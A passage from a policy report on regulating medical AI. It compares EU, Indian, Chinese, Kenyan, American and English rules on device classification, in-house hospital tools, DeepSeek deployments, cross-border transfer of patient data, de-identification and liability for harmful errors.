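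Until 2028, the AI Act requires much less of the clinic. The clinic must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus weakened even this requirement. The European Union specified that employers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The plan to take devices out of the AI Act's main rules

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law. Its stated purpose is to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). The proposal would put some software in lower risk classes and end the five-year limit on certificates. It would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly.

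None of this is law yet. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, according to *Medizinprodukte* by TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text.

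Manufacturers mainly argue that the present system keeps useful products from patients. MedTech Europe's *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025) blames device law for certification bottlenecks, fewer available products and unsustainable pressure on small companies. The AI Act adds a second set of requirements for risk management, documentation and quality systems, which could delay a launch by months for a start-up with ten employees. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that specialists at a Barcelona conference also called for a simpler framework.

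It is harder to show what patients have lost. Device law may not be what kept ChatGPT Health out of Europe, and a delay harms patients only if the product works.

The complaint about double assessment is also weaker than it was. The Omnibus makes the AI requirements part of the ordinary device assessment, so the start-up would deal with one notified body and could run one quality system. The Commission must also adopt rules by August 2027 that limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. A shortage of qualified assessors could still cause delays. Notified bodies for devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and the Omnibus has a separate code for generative AI. If few of the 51 bodies qualify for that code, makers of language models will have to wait for an assessment.

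Opponents of the move fear that it would remove AI-specific safeguards. TÜV-Verband warns that fewer independent checks and lower requirements for AI could create safety gaps. Its members earn money from such checks, while MedTech Europe's members pay for them. TÜV-Verband would prefer lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a good record. This approach suits language models poorly, because a manufacturer's good record with one model is weak evidence about the next model its vendor supplies.

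How much protection would disappear depends on what replaces the AI Act's rules. The Omnibus contains two precedents. When the European Union moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For aviation, it only required future rules to take the AI Act's requirements into account. The machinery precedent is clearly safer for patients, but the requirements that the Commission must carry over include only those on matters such as data and human oversight, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. If lawmakers copied this precedent for medical devices, a manufacturer would still have to design for oversight, but the AI Act would no longer require the clinic to assign a competent person to carry out that oversight.

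Patients would lose little if the overlapping paperwork were merged, because device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. But the AI Act also requires data suited to the setting and places duties on clinics, and device law has no close equivalent to either. Lawmakers should write both into device law before they move devices to Section B.

### When a hospital becomes the maker

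Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, a hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties if it changes a device's intended purpose or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance, even if the hospital sells nothing. Suppose a hospital in Riga adds a translation program to the fever tool so that Russian-speaking parents can answer its questions. The exception for translating a leaflet wouldn't apply, because the program changes what the model receives and what the parents read. The hospital could therefore become legally responsible for the whole product.

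Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a hospital becomes the "provider", the Act's term for the maker, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives a general system a purpose that makes it high-risk. Mathes, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology*, warn that any modification or in-house operation of a general-purpose model can turn a clinic into a provider. This depends partly on what the model is used for. A hospital that runs a downloaded model to draft staff newsletters has few duties because that use isn't high-risk, but the same model becomes a medical device once the hospital sets it up to suggest diagnoses.

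A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can use an exemption in Article 5 of the Medical Device Regulation. It does not need to involve a notified body, but the tool must still meet the Regulation's basic safety and performance requirements. The hospital must have a suitable quality system, publish a declaration and review its experience with the tool. It may not transfer the tool to another legal entity. It must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. This will become harder as companies certify more generative products.

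The exemption also seems to reduce the hospital's duties under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) applies only where device law requires an outside assessment, and an in-house device does not need one.

| What the hospital does | Device law | AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a certified tool as instructed | User | Deployer |
| Adds its own translation step to a certified tool | Probably manufacturer | Probably provider |
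| Sets up a general model to suggest diagnoses on its own wards | In-house exemption, if it meets the conditions | Provider, but probably not of a high-risk system |
| Does the same for emergency triage | Same exemption | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Passes its tool to a separate hospital | Manufacturer with full duties | Provider of a high-risk system if in class IIa or above |

A hospital's in-house tool could therefore face fewer checks than a company's product that does the same job. This is reasonable for a university hospital with its own engineers, but riskier for a small clinic that downloads an open-weight model and writes a page of instructions for it, because nobody outside the clinic has to review the tool before it reaches patients.

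A hospital that does become the provider of a high-risk system will need information about the model inside it. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access. This requirement does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A company whose terms already rule out diagnosis and treatment could easily add such a sentence, and the hospital would then have to prove the tool's safety without the company's help.

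## India and China: two national systems of control

India and China have no rule as clear as Europe's on which duties a hospital takes on when it builds a tool on a downloaded model, although hundreds of Chinese hospitals have installed such models. India, like Europe, decides whether software is a medical device mainly by what its maker intends it to do, while China also considers where the software's data come from. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's own words would therefore normally need a licence in India but may fall outside device law in China.

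### Licences in India

India's Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) regulates both medicines and medical devices. According to Conventus Law, India brought devices, including software, within the legal definition of a "drug" in February 2020, so an Act of 1940 now applies to them. Under the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, a company needs a licence before it sells device software, but it only has to register most software in the lowest risk class.

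On 21 October 2025, CDSCO published draft guidance on how the Rules apply to software, and MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference* (2026) dates the final version to 21 July 2026. CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) excludes software for general wellness, medical teaching and hospital administration. It has no exemption like the American one for advice that a professional can check, so the nurses' fever tool would be a device.

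The risk classes run from A to D and match IMDRF's four categories. The fever tool would be in class C if the child's situation is critical and in class B if it is serious. For software made in India, CDSCO licenses classes C and D and the states license A and B, so state officials who have never assessed a language model could review a class B tool from a start-up in Bengaluru. CDSCO licenses all imported software.

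The applicant normally has to show that its software is substantially equivalent to a device that CDSCO has already approved. If no similar device exists, the manufacturer needs permission for a clinical investigation. CDSCO can waive the investigation only if, among other conditions, there is no evidence or "theoretical possibility" that the software will perform differently in the Indian population. A language model tested on American patients in English could hardly meet that condition, since India's languages alone give reason to expect a difference.

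A new version that affects safety or effectiveness needs approval before release, while smaller changes only require notification. The manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, including how it would return to the old version if something went wrong, but even under an approved plan, each major change needs its own approval. Replacing the model inside the fever tool would presumably be a major change, so a vendor that did this without notice could put the start-up in breach of the Rules.

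### Binding rules, advice and 22 languages

None of the 22 "scheduled" languages in India's constitution is among the nine in HealMed. Under CDSCO's guidance, manufacturers should consider "language and interface accessibility" when they test whether people can use the software. Where relevant, they should also assess and reduce clinically significant differences in performance across "demographic, geographic, linguistic, and healthcare-system contexts". The guidance is more explicit than the EU's AI Act, which refers to the setting of use without mentioning language.

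However, the guidance is only advice. According to its cover notice, it is meant to create public awareness and is not for legal or professional use. CDSCO adds that the guidance reflects current practice and is not a new control. Officials who review applications will probably still expect companies to follow it, but they could refuse a licence only under the Rules. A manufacturer could also decide that language was not "relevant" to its product, for example because nurses type in English, even if their patients speak Tamil.

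The *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India*, which the health minister launched on 17 February 2026, is also advisory. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare describes it as a guiding framework rather than a centralised mandate, partly because India's states are responsible for health and private providers deliver most care.

| Text | Legal force | Main content |
|---|---|---|
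| Drugs and Cosmetics Act (1940) and Medical Devices Rules (2017) | Binding | Licences, risk classes, approval of major changes, reports of unexpected serious harm within 15 days |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | Binding | Use of patients' data |
| CDSCO's software guidance (July 2026) | Advice | What to submit, including evidence for Indian patients and settings |
| The health ministry's strategy (February 2026) | Advice | 32 recommendations on testing, liability, data, training and purchasing |

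The ministry wants riskier tools to face more demanding tests. High-risk tools would need prospective studies, with separate results for different groups and care settings. Developers would test a tool where people will use it and keep checking it afterwards. The ministry gives clinical decision support as an example of software that could face strict oversight.

The strategy is much weaker on language. Its preface states that AI systems must "function reliably across geographies, languages, and care settings", but none of the 32 recommendations mentions languages. The two closest recommendations are that data should represent the people and settings a tool is meant for, and that users should be able to understand the tool's limitations. A company could follow both with a tool that works well in Hindi but badly in Santali.

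It would make more sense to require tests in the languages that patients and staff use at the clinics where a company wants to sell its tool than in all 22 of India's scheduled languages. That list includes Sanskrit, which very few people speak at home, and omits Bhojpuri, which tens of millions speak.

Along with the national strategy for AI in healthcare, India's health minister launched BODH, a benchmarking platform that the technical university IIT Kanpur built with the National Health Authority (Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026)). According to News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026), BODH can test models on varied real-world health data without sharing the data. If BODH published a separate score for each language, states could buy only tools that score adequately in the languages their patients speak,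 without waiting for a new law.

### Language in the national telemedicine service

eSanjeevani, the government's telemedicine service, connects patients and local health workers with doctors elsewhere. It had handled over 476 million consultations by June 2026, according to the Gates Foundation's *Building Intelligence into India's Healthcare Story*. Yet IMPRI's *eSanjeevani* reports that the platform operates only in English. A health worker who hears a patient's story in Marathi has to enter it in English, which makes the worker an unofficial medical translator.

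In March 2025 the opposition leader Mallikarjun Kharge asked the government whether it planned to add all regional languages to eSanjeevani (Rajya Sabha's *Challenges in the Implementation of eSanjeevani* (2025)). IMPRI describes a pilot that uses Bhashini, the government's translation system, to let workers record a patient's history in a local language and send a transcript to the specialist. In January 2026 the National Health Authority signed a broader agreement for Bhashini to translate on its platforms, including the public health insurance scheme and the national system for digital health records (Construction World's *BHASHINI, NHA Sign MoU to Enable Multilingual Digital Health* (2026)).

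eSanjeevani also has software that suggests diagnoses to the doctor. Its developer, Wadhwani AI, explains that the software works from structured forms and covers 31 possible diagnoses, so it is much narrower than a chatbot. Forms avoid part of the language problem, because their wording is fixed. Translating a patient's own words is harder. If the Bhashini transcript leaves out that a pain spreads to the left arm, neither the software nor the doctor will know that anything is missing.

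It is unclear whether the translation step needs a license. CDSCO's guidance excludes software that only transfers, converts or communicates data, and a translation system could plausibly fit this description. But a company that builds translation into a licensed device has to explain how the translation affects the device's safety. Device law could therefore cover a translation error in a private company's product but not the same error in a public telemedicine call.

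Official figures also do not show how often doctors use the suggestions. The ministry's strategy states that more than 282 million consultations had used AI-generated diagnoses since April 2023. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 282 million consultations in total between April 2023 and November 2025, and says AI-recommended diagnoses helped 12 million patients, equivalent to about 4% of the consultations. One explanation is that the software ran in every consultation but doctors accepted its suggestion in only a few. A regulator monitoring the tool would need to know, for each language, how often it ran and how often doctors accepted its suggestions.

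### China looks at the data

Little has been written in English about China's rules. Two of the more useful accounts date from late 2025, so they do not cover anything regulators have done since. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes the classification principles that the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), the device regulator, issued on 1 July 2021. Under these principles, AI software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its core function is to process "medical device data", such as scans, heart tracings and blood pressure readings. A photo from an ordinary camera also counts as medical device data if its purpose is to diagnose a skin disease. Patients' descriptions of their symptoms and the written conclusions of test reports do not count.

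China has three regulatory classes, of which class III is the strictest. The class of a piece of software depends on what it does with the data. Software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment is in class III if its safety and effectiveness are not yet fully proven. Software that only measures or processes data for reference is in class II.

These principles suit software that looks for tumours in scans, but they classify language models oddly. If a mother types that her son is burning up and a fever tool suggests malaria, the tool has processed only her words and may not count as a medical device. If she adds a thermometer reading of 39.2 °C, the tool has arguably processed device data and could be in class III. The advice may be the same in both cases, and equally dangerous if wrong. A company could avoid regulation by leaving out the measurements that would make its advice safer.

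Wang and Zhou propose a test, based partly on the American exemption, for products that contain DeepSeek, an open-weight model from a Chinese company of the same name. They would regulate such a product if it processes medical data for a medical purpose and doctors mainly rely on its recommendations. The 2021 principles, as they describe them, contain no such test of reliance. The test would be hard to apply in advance, because how far doctors rely on a tool becomes clear only once they use it.

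### Doctors must diagnose and prescribe

China also regulates the use of AI through its rules on medical practice, which apply whether or not the software counts as a medical device. Wang and Zhou report that AI is allowed to assist with a diagnosis, but a qualified doctor must make the final one. The 2022 rules on online care require the treating doctor to issue prescriptions and prohibit AI from generating them automatically. In February 2025, the medical insurance authority in Hunan province repeated the ban in a notice about retail pharmacies.

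A system that prescribed an antibiotic without a doctor would therefore be illegal in Chinese online care. It is less clear whether a doctor may sign a prescription drafted by DeepSeek. If this is allowed, a hurried doctor could comply with the law while approving forty drafts an hour. The studies in Kenya and Nigeria suggest that such a doctor would miss many errors.

A third set of rules, China's interim measures on generative AI services, applies to the providers of generative models. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, but these steps do not establish that the service gives sound medical advice. The measures exempt organisations that use a model without offering it to the public, so a hospital that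 installs DeepSeek only for its doctors should not need to register it. A hospital chatbot for patients might need registration, but little information is available in English on how the authorities treat such chatbots.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the measures for placing duties on the companies that supply models while doing too little about the hospitals that adapt and use them. It argues that hospitals should be responsible for validating their tools, monitoring risks and publishing results.

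### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Wang and Zhou report that more than 830 hospitals had installed DeepSeek on their own systems by June. Installing it locally costs relatively little and keeps patients' data under the hospital's control. Wang and Zhou found no government order requiring all top-tier hospitals to adopt AI by 2025, although some foreign coverage attributed the rapid adoption to one. The health authorities had only published a list of 84 possible uses of AI in November 2024.

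Jiang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them. The first was on 10 February 2025, and there were 37 within a month. The earliest study they found of DeepSeek's performance in health care appeared on 28 February, so many hospitals installed the model when there was almost no published evidence on it.

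| What the hospitals announced | Deployments (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Helps with diagnosis | 35 |
| Recommends treatment or drugs | 23 |
| Tested before use | 21 |
| Gave a test result | 13 |
| Named any risks | 5 |
| Explained how the test was done | 0 |

Hospitals announced 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, higher than the 62% to 89% found in studies that compared DeepSeek's answers with a known correct diagnosis. None of the studies tested a hospital's own version, so the hospitals' figures could be right for their particular tasks. But the 100% figure was for "negative" pathology slides. If "negative" means without disease, software that called every slide healthy would also have scored 100%.

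The research was not very strong either. Half of the studies used 21 cases or fewer. If a tool gets 19 of 21 cases right, it scores 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. None of the hospitals reported comparing results between groups of patients, so readers can't tell from the announcements how well the tools work for Tibetan or Uyghur speakers.

Some hospitals may have tested DeepSeek carefully without publishing the details. Announcements also do not show how often doctors use a tool. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* likewise relied mainly on hospitals' WeChat accounts, although it sampled hospitals at ten levels instead of only the best. Jiang and colleagues suspect that testing is worse outside the top 100, and they think publicity on social media pushed hospitals to adopt DeepSeek quickly to avoid looking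 outdated.

In March 2025, two groups of Chinese specialists in health law and medical AI proposed a voluntary remedy in a published consensus on installing DeepSeek. It recommends that a hospital first assess whether the tool meets a clinical need, whether its own data and equipment are good enough, and what the legal and ethical risks are. The consensus came out after most of the deployments that Jiang and colleagues counted.

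Patients also have doubts. Wang and Zhou describe one who brought DeepSeek's answer to an appointment. The doctor consulted DeepSeek too, which left the patient unsure whose judgement they were getting. Wang and Zhou found no court case in China over harm from medical AI. A widely shared report of a Beijing trial in which a family claimed 3 million yuan turned out to be invented.

### A downloaded model with no obvious manufacturer

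Device law depends on there being a manufacturer, but DeepSeek only published a general-purpose model and did not sell these hospitals a diagnostic product. A hospital gives the software a medical purpose when it connects the model to its records and tells doctors to use it for diagnosis, but perhaps no one has applied for a licence or even thought of themselves as a manufacturer.

The answer is easier if a start-up sells the tool. In India the start-up would be the manufacturer, because it gives the product its medical purpose. CDSCO's guidance treats open-source software as a component of the finished product. The manufacturer should list it, watch for security flaws and secure its connections to the rest of the system. But CDSCO expects applicants to disclose the data used to train the model and where it came from. The start-up cannot do this for a downloaded model unless the original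 developer has published the information, though it can test the finished tool thoroughly.

It is much less clear whether a hospital needs a licence to build a tool for its own wards. India's commercial licences are for making or importing devices for sale or distribution, and the guidance does not cover tools that hospitals build for themselves. The hospital could argue that it needs no licence because it sells nothing, but CDSCO could reply that the tool has a medical purpose and is therefore a device, whoever made it.

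In China the question may arise only after a patient is harmed. Wang and Zhou expect that if a locally installed DeepSeek contributes to a misdiagnosis, the hospital and its doctors are more likely to be liable for negligent treatment than anyone is for a defective product. Product liability does not require proof of fault, whereas a claim over treatment normally does. A patient harmed by a tool that the hospital built could therefore have a harder case to prove than if the hospital had bought the same tool from a company.

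| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| When diagnostic software is a device | When its maker intends a medical purpose | When it also mainly processes data from medical devices |
| Start-up that sells a tool built on an open-weight model | Needs a licence as manufacturer | Must register the tool if it is a device |
| Hospital that builds one for its own doctors | Not addressed in the guidance | Registration unclear; hospital liable if at fault |
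| Developer that only publishes the model | Probably no device duties | Duties as a provider if it also runs a public service |

Wang and Zhou would make algorithm developers responsible for checking their training data, warning users and monitoring the system after sale. This works for a company with customers, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know which hospitals have downloaded it, and so cannot warn them or see whether one has retrained it on its own records. Once a hospital has retrained the model, it is also debatable who the "developer" is.

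There is a good case for treating the hospital as the manufacturer, because it chooses the tool's purpose and version and is the only party that can test the tool with its own patients and staff. The main objection is that a district hospital cannot run a manufacturer's quality system or pay for a clinical investigation. If the law required both, the hospital would probably drop the project, and its doctors might put the same questions to a chatbot on their phones, where nobody would check the answers or protect the patients' data.

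A lighter set of duties would meet most of this objection. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use could notify the regulator, name a person responsible, record the exact version, and publish its test methods and results for each language its patients speak. This resembles Europe's exemption for in-house devices, but adds the reporting by language. The full licence would apply once anyone outside the hospital used the tool. For example, a state government that copied one hospital's tool to 500 rural clinics would need a licence even if it gave the tool away.

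## Patient data that crosses a border

Chinese hospitals that run DeepSeek on their own servers can keep patients' records in the building. Many clinics have no such servers and send their notes to a model in another country. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, sends notes repeatedly during a visit. Korom and colleagues report more than 8,000 calls to the model a day at a company with just over 1,000 visits a day, so the model receives a patient's notes about eight times per visit on average, in increasingly complete drafts.

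Suppose a Nairobi clinic with a similar system sees a 34-year-old woman who has a cough, is losing weight and takes HIV drugs. The clinical officer types these details into her record, and the software sends them to a model in the United States.

### One note under Kenyan law

Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019) sets the rules for each step. Before collecting the woman's data, the clinic must, as far as practicable, tell her why it wants the data, who else will receive them and what safeguards apply. A poster about "digital records" would hardly be enough if a foreign company will receive what she says. If the processing is likely to put patients' rights at high risk, the clinic must also submit an impact assessment 60 days before the processing starts. AI Consult can work with any general model, so an engineer could switch vendors quickly, but the clinic would need a new contract and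 probably a new notice and assessment.

Next, the software removes her name. The note may still not be anonymous, because the Act requires that the patient is "no longer identifiable", and her age, neighbourhood, job and HIV treatment might together identify her. The clinic should therefore assume that the Act still applies.

The *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026) from Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner lists four possible grounds for sending personal data abroad: safeguards, a decision that the other country's protection is adequate, necessity, and consent. But for sensitive data, which include health status, section 49 of the Data Protection Act requires both the patient's consent and confirmation of safeguards.

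The guidance accepts three things as evidence of safeguards, but none suits this clinic well. The United States cannot ratify the African Union's data convention. Binding corporate rules apply only within a group of companies. The two governments would have to negotiate a reciprocal agreement. The remaining option is a contract that binds the vendor to protection "essentially equivalent" to Kenya's.

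Consent also has to be free and specific. The woman's consent to research on her records does not cover sending them abroad for her own treatment. If she refuses to have them sent, the clinic should still treat her, so the software needs a way to switch the model off for a single patient.

The vendor must process the note according to the clinic's instructions, under a written contract. If it does anything else with the data, the Act treats it as a controller, fully responsible for that use. The Act also covers foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya. The silent runs in the 2025 study, when officers could not see the model's replies, would be hard to defend as necessary for those patients' care, so they need a separate justification, such as research.

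The vendor may store the note only as long as the purpose requires. Under regulations from 2021, anyone who processes data to provide primary care must use a server in Kenya or keep at least one copy there. The clinic can therefore use a foreign model if it keeps a copy of the record in Kenya.

Training a commercial model on the note is a new purpose, so it needs either the woman's express consent or both a law that permits it and prior notice to her. The research exemption covers data processed "only for research purposes", and a company would struggle to claim it for a product it sells.

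Enforcement is weak. The highest administrative fine is 5 million shillings (about US$39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, *whichever is lower*, so even the largest AI company would pay at most 5 million shillings. The Commissioner can also suspend a transfer, which is a bigger threat.

### The same note elsewhere

HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, does not apply to the Nairobi note, even though the note is on an American server. It covers American insurers, most American providers and the companies that handle data for them. If the woman had gone to a hospital in Boston, HIPAA would apply to the same model on the same server, and the hospital would need a business associate agreement, which is a contract with the vendor. Fareed and colleagues add that HIPAA calls for encrypted processing, access controls and breach detection. The Nairobi clinic has to put such protections in its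 own contract.

HIPAA does not ban sending patient records abroad, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of bulk health data about Americans to China and five other countries, even when names have been removed.

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers care by people bound to secrecy, so a clinic in Lisbon would not usually need consent to process the note. To transfer the note, it could choose an American company certified under a 2023 arrangement that the European Commission considers adequate, or use standard contract clauses and check that American law does not undermine them. A patient in Lisbon may therefore have less say over the transfer than one in Nairobi, but the regulator has more power and can impose fines of up to €20 million or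 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

India's 2023 data protection law has no special category for health data. It allows transfers to any country that the government has not restricted. Most relevant here, patients must be able to read the request for consent in English or any of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Under the implementing rules of November 2025, most duties start in May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 allow a transfer if the patient consents or a contract with her requires it, provided the recipient protects the data equally well.

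China has the strictest rules. Its personal information law requires separate consent for using health data and for sending them abroad. Under 2024 rules, an organisation that exports sensitive data on 10,000 or more people in a year normally needs a government security assessment. A chain with 1,000 visits a day would reach that number within weeks. Health authorities have also banned storing population health data on foreign servers since 2014, so in practice the note would stay in China.

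| Step | Kenya | US (HIPAA, American patient) | EU | India (2023 law) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Notice that names recipients | Privacy notice; no consent needed for treatment | Article 9 exception, such as care | Consent, or data volunteered for a stated purpose | Separate consent |
| When removing identifiers ends protection | Patient no longer identifiable | 18 kinds of identifier gone, or an expert finds the risk very small | No reasonably likely way to identify the patient | Patient no longer identifiable | Patient not identifiable and the change irreversible |
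| Transfer | Consent and safeguards | No general ban | Adequacy decision or contract clauses | Allowed unless the government restricts it | Separate consent, plus contract, certification or state assessment |
| Processing by a vendor | Written contract | Business associate agreement | Written contract | Valid contract | Agreement and supervision |
| Storage | At least one copy in Kenya | No rule on place | Place depends on transfer rules | Government may require some data to stay | In China |
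| Training a commercial model | Express consent, or a law plus notice | Patient's authorisation, or identifiers removed | New legal basis and Article 9 exception | Usually new consent | New separate consent |

### Removing names in other languages

All five systems relax or end protection once a note no longer identifies anyone, so much depends on how well software finds the identifiers. The software has to recognize names, including ones that are also ordinary words. *Neema* and *Baraka* are common names in Kenya and also the Swahili words for grace and blessing. Many Kenyans call a woman by her child's name, so "Mama Brian" identifies two people. Capital letters do little to help a program find names in German, where every noun is capitalized, and Chinese and Thai have no capitals or spaces between words.

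Addresses and identity numbers differ too. An American program may look for a street number and a ZIP code and miss a Nairobi address such as "behind the petrol station in Umoja". An American Social Security number has nine digits, while an Indian Aadhaar number has twelve. A Chinese identity number contains the holder's date of birth, so a program that misses the number leaves the date of birth in the record, even if it removes all other dates.

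*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine de-identification programs on 100 English clinical templates, filled in with 16 sets of names that differed by race, sex, popularity and decade. Most of the programs had significant gaps between groups in how well they removed the names. This is the most relevant result for Nairobi, where clinicians write in English about patients with Kenyan names. A program that handles English well could still fail to remove those names.

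De-identification programs do well when developers have local examples. *Automatic De-identification of Medical Texts in Spanish* (Marimon, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition on 1,000 Spanish case reports with invented identifiers. The best system scored about 0.97, where 1 means removing every identifier and nothing else. Real notes are messier than case reports, and a team working in Swahili or Hausa would probably have to build such a collection first.

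If each note has five identifiers and a de-identification program finds each with a probability of 0.97, about 14% of notes will still contain at least one, or about 140 of every 1,000 notes a clinic processes in a day. A clinic should therefore remove identifiers to reduce the harm from a leak, but still have the contract and consent it would need if it had removed nothing.

### A hosted model or a local one

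A small model running on the clinic's own computer avoids the transfer, so nobody has to explain to patients that their data goes to American servers or persuade a regulator that a foreign contract is good enough. The clinic still has to secure that computer, because a thief who takes an unencrypted laptop may get every record on it. The computer also has to handle the load quickly enough for the advice to be useful. Penda's 8,000 daily calls to the model come to about 500 for each of its 16 clinics, and advice no longer helped officers there if it arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient.

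The main drawback of small models is that they have done much worse than frontier models in languages such as Hausa, and bad advice can hurt a patient more than a leak would. But a leak may be worse for a patient with HIV whose employer might find out. The clinic cannot decide for every patient which risk is worse, so it has good reason to ask them.

Several compromises are possible. A local model could strip identifiers from a note before it goes to a hosted model, or a large hospital could run a bigger open-weight model itself. A vendor could also host its frontier model in a Kenyan data centre, although American authorities can order an American company to hand over data that it holds abroad. The most attractive option is to offer the local model to patients who refuse the transfer. But the clinic would then have to validate two tools, and it should tell those patients that they might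 get worse advice.

### Kenya's agreement with the United States

Kenyan courts have spent a year considering a much larger transfer. On 4 December 2025 the Kenyan and American governments signed a health agreement worth US$2.45 billion, of which the United States was to pay US$1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026). Under a separate data agreement, the two governments would jointly choose which data systems to include, and Kenya would supply login credentials where appropriate, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*.

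Kenya's health minister promised that shared data would be "de-identified and aggregated", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). Two weeks after the signing, allAfrica reported that an American spokesperson had said the data belonged to Kenya and did not identify anyone. Kenya's government later told the Court of Appeal that blocking the deal threatened programmes for about 1.4 million people, and that interrupting HIV and tuberculosis treatment could lead to drug resistance.

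The petitioners included the Consumer Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah. They objected to the lack of public participation and feared permanent harm from the export of medical data. The federation argued that once the data were abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall them or oversee their use (Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026)). The public was debating the agreement before the government published it (JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026)).

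Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) examined the agreement's terms in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*. Kenya would withhold data on individuals only "to the maximum extent practical". Kenya would own the data, and its law would prevail in a disagreement, but the researchers found no clear way for it to check what the United States did with the data or to compel deletion. They call this ownership without control. Totals can also identify people. If a district has three patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis, neighbours may be able to identify all three from a table of cases by age and sex.

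Their criticism seems right to me​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

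## Who answers for an error: the United Kingdom, Europe's liability law and Utah

Data law gives the woman in Nairobi some say over where her notes go, but it does little for her if the model's wrong advice harms her. In most countries she can get compensation only by showing that a clinician or clinic was negligent (malpractice) or that a product was defective. Few governments have settled how either rule applies to AI. The WHO Regional Office for Europe surveyed its member states for *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025), and 50 of the 53 responded. Fewer than one in ten had liability standards for AI in health, and 86% called legal uncertainty a barrier to adopting it. Courts in countries without such standards would still have to decide a case, but nobody can be sure beforehand how they would rule.

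### A weekly drug taken every day

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week. Taking the same dose every day can shut down the bone marrow, and patients have died from this mistake. Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes it to a woman who reads only Arabic. The doctor writes correct instructions, but a language model translates "every week" as "every day". The doctor can't read Arabic and approves the leaflet. Twelve days later the woman has taken twelve weeks' worth of tablets and is in intensive care.

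To win a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard the law expects, and so caused her a loss. The duty and the loss are obvious. Causation is also fairly easy to show, because the empty packet matches the leaflet. The parties would argue about the standard, and specifically about whether anyone should have caught an error in a language nobody on the ward could read.

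### The claim in England

A patient harmed by an error can't sue the model because it has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes two existing routes: clinical negligence claims against hospitals and doctors, and product liability claims against manufacturers.

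She would almost certainly claim against the hospital first. NHS Resolution, which runs the schemes that pay negligence claims against the health service in England, expects claims to be far more likely against the treating organisation than against the software's maker. According to its guidance, the standard of care still comes from two older cases. Under *Bolam*, a court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what this doctor did. Under *Bolitho*, those doctors' opinion must also be logically defensible. If many hospitals hand out translations that no member of staff can read, the practice might pass the *Bolam* test, but it should fail *Bolitho* for a drug like methotrexate.

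No court has yet clarified how these tests apply to AI, but in 2018 the High Court decided a similar case that did not involve AI, *Rajatheepan v Barking, Havering and Redbridge*. A Tamil-speaking mother went home from a London hospital without understanding the advice on feeding her newborn son, who then suffered brain damage. The court found the hospital trust negligent because staff had not given her advice she could understand. A trust that told a patient the wrong dose in Arabic would be in a weaker position than this one.

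The doctor would not normally pay. NHS Resolution's cover applies even if staff use AI outside approved processes, provided they are treating NHS patients as part of their job. It does not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. The trust may then try to recover the money from the maker. NHS Resolution advises trusts to include a way to do this in their contracts and to require the maker to hold enough insurance. A trust without these terms could have to pay the full amount itself.

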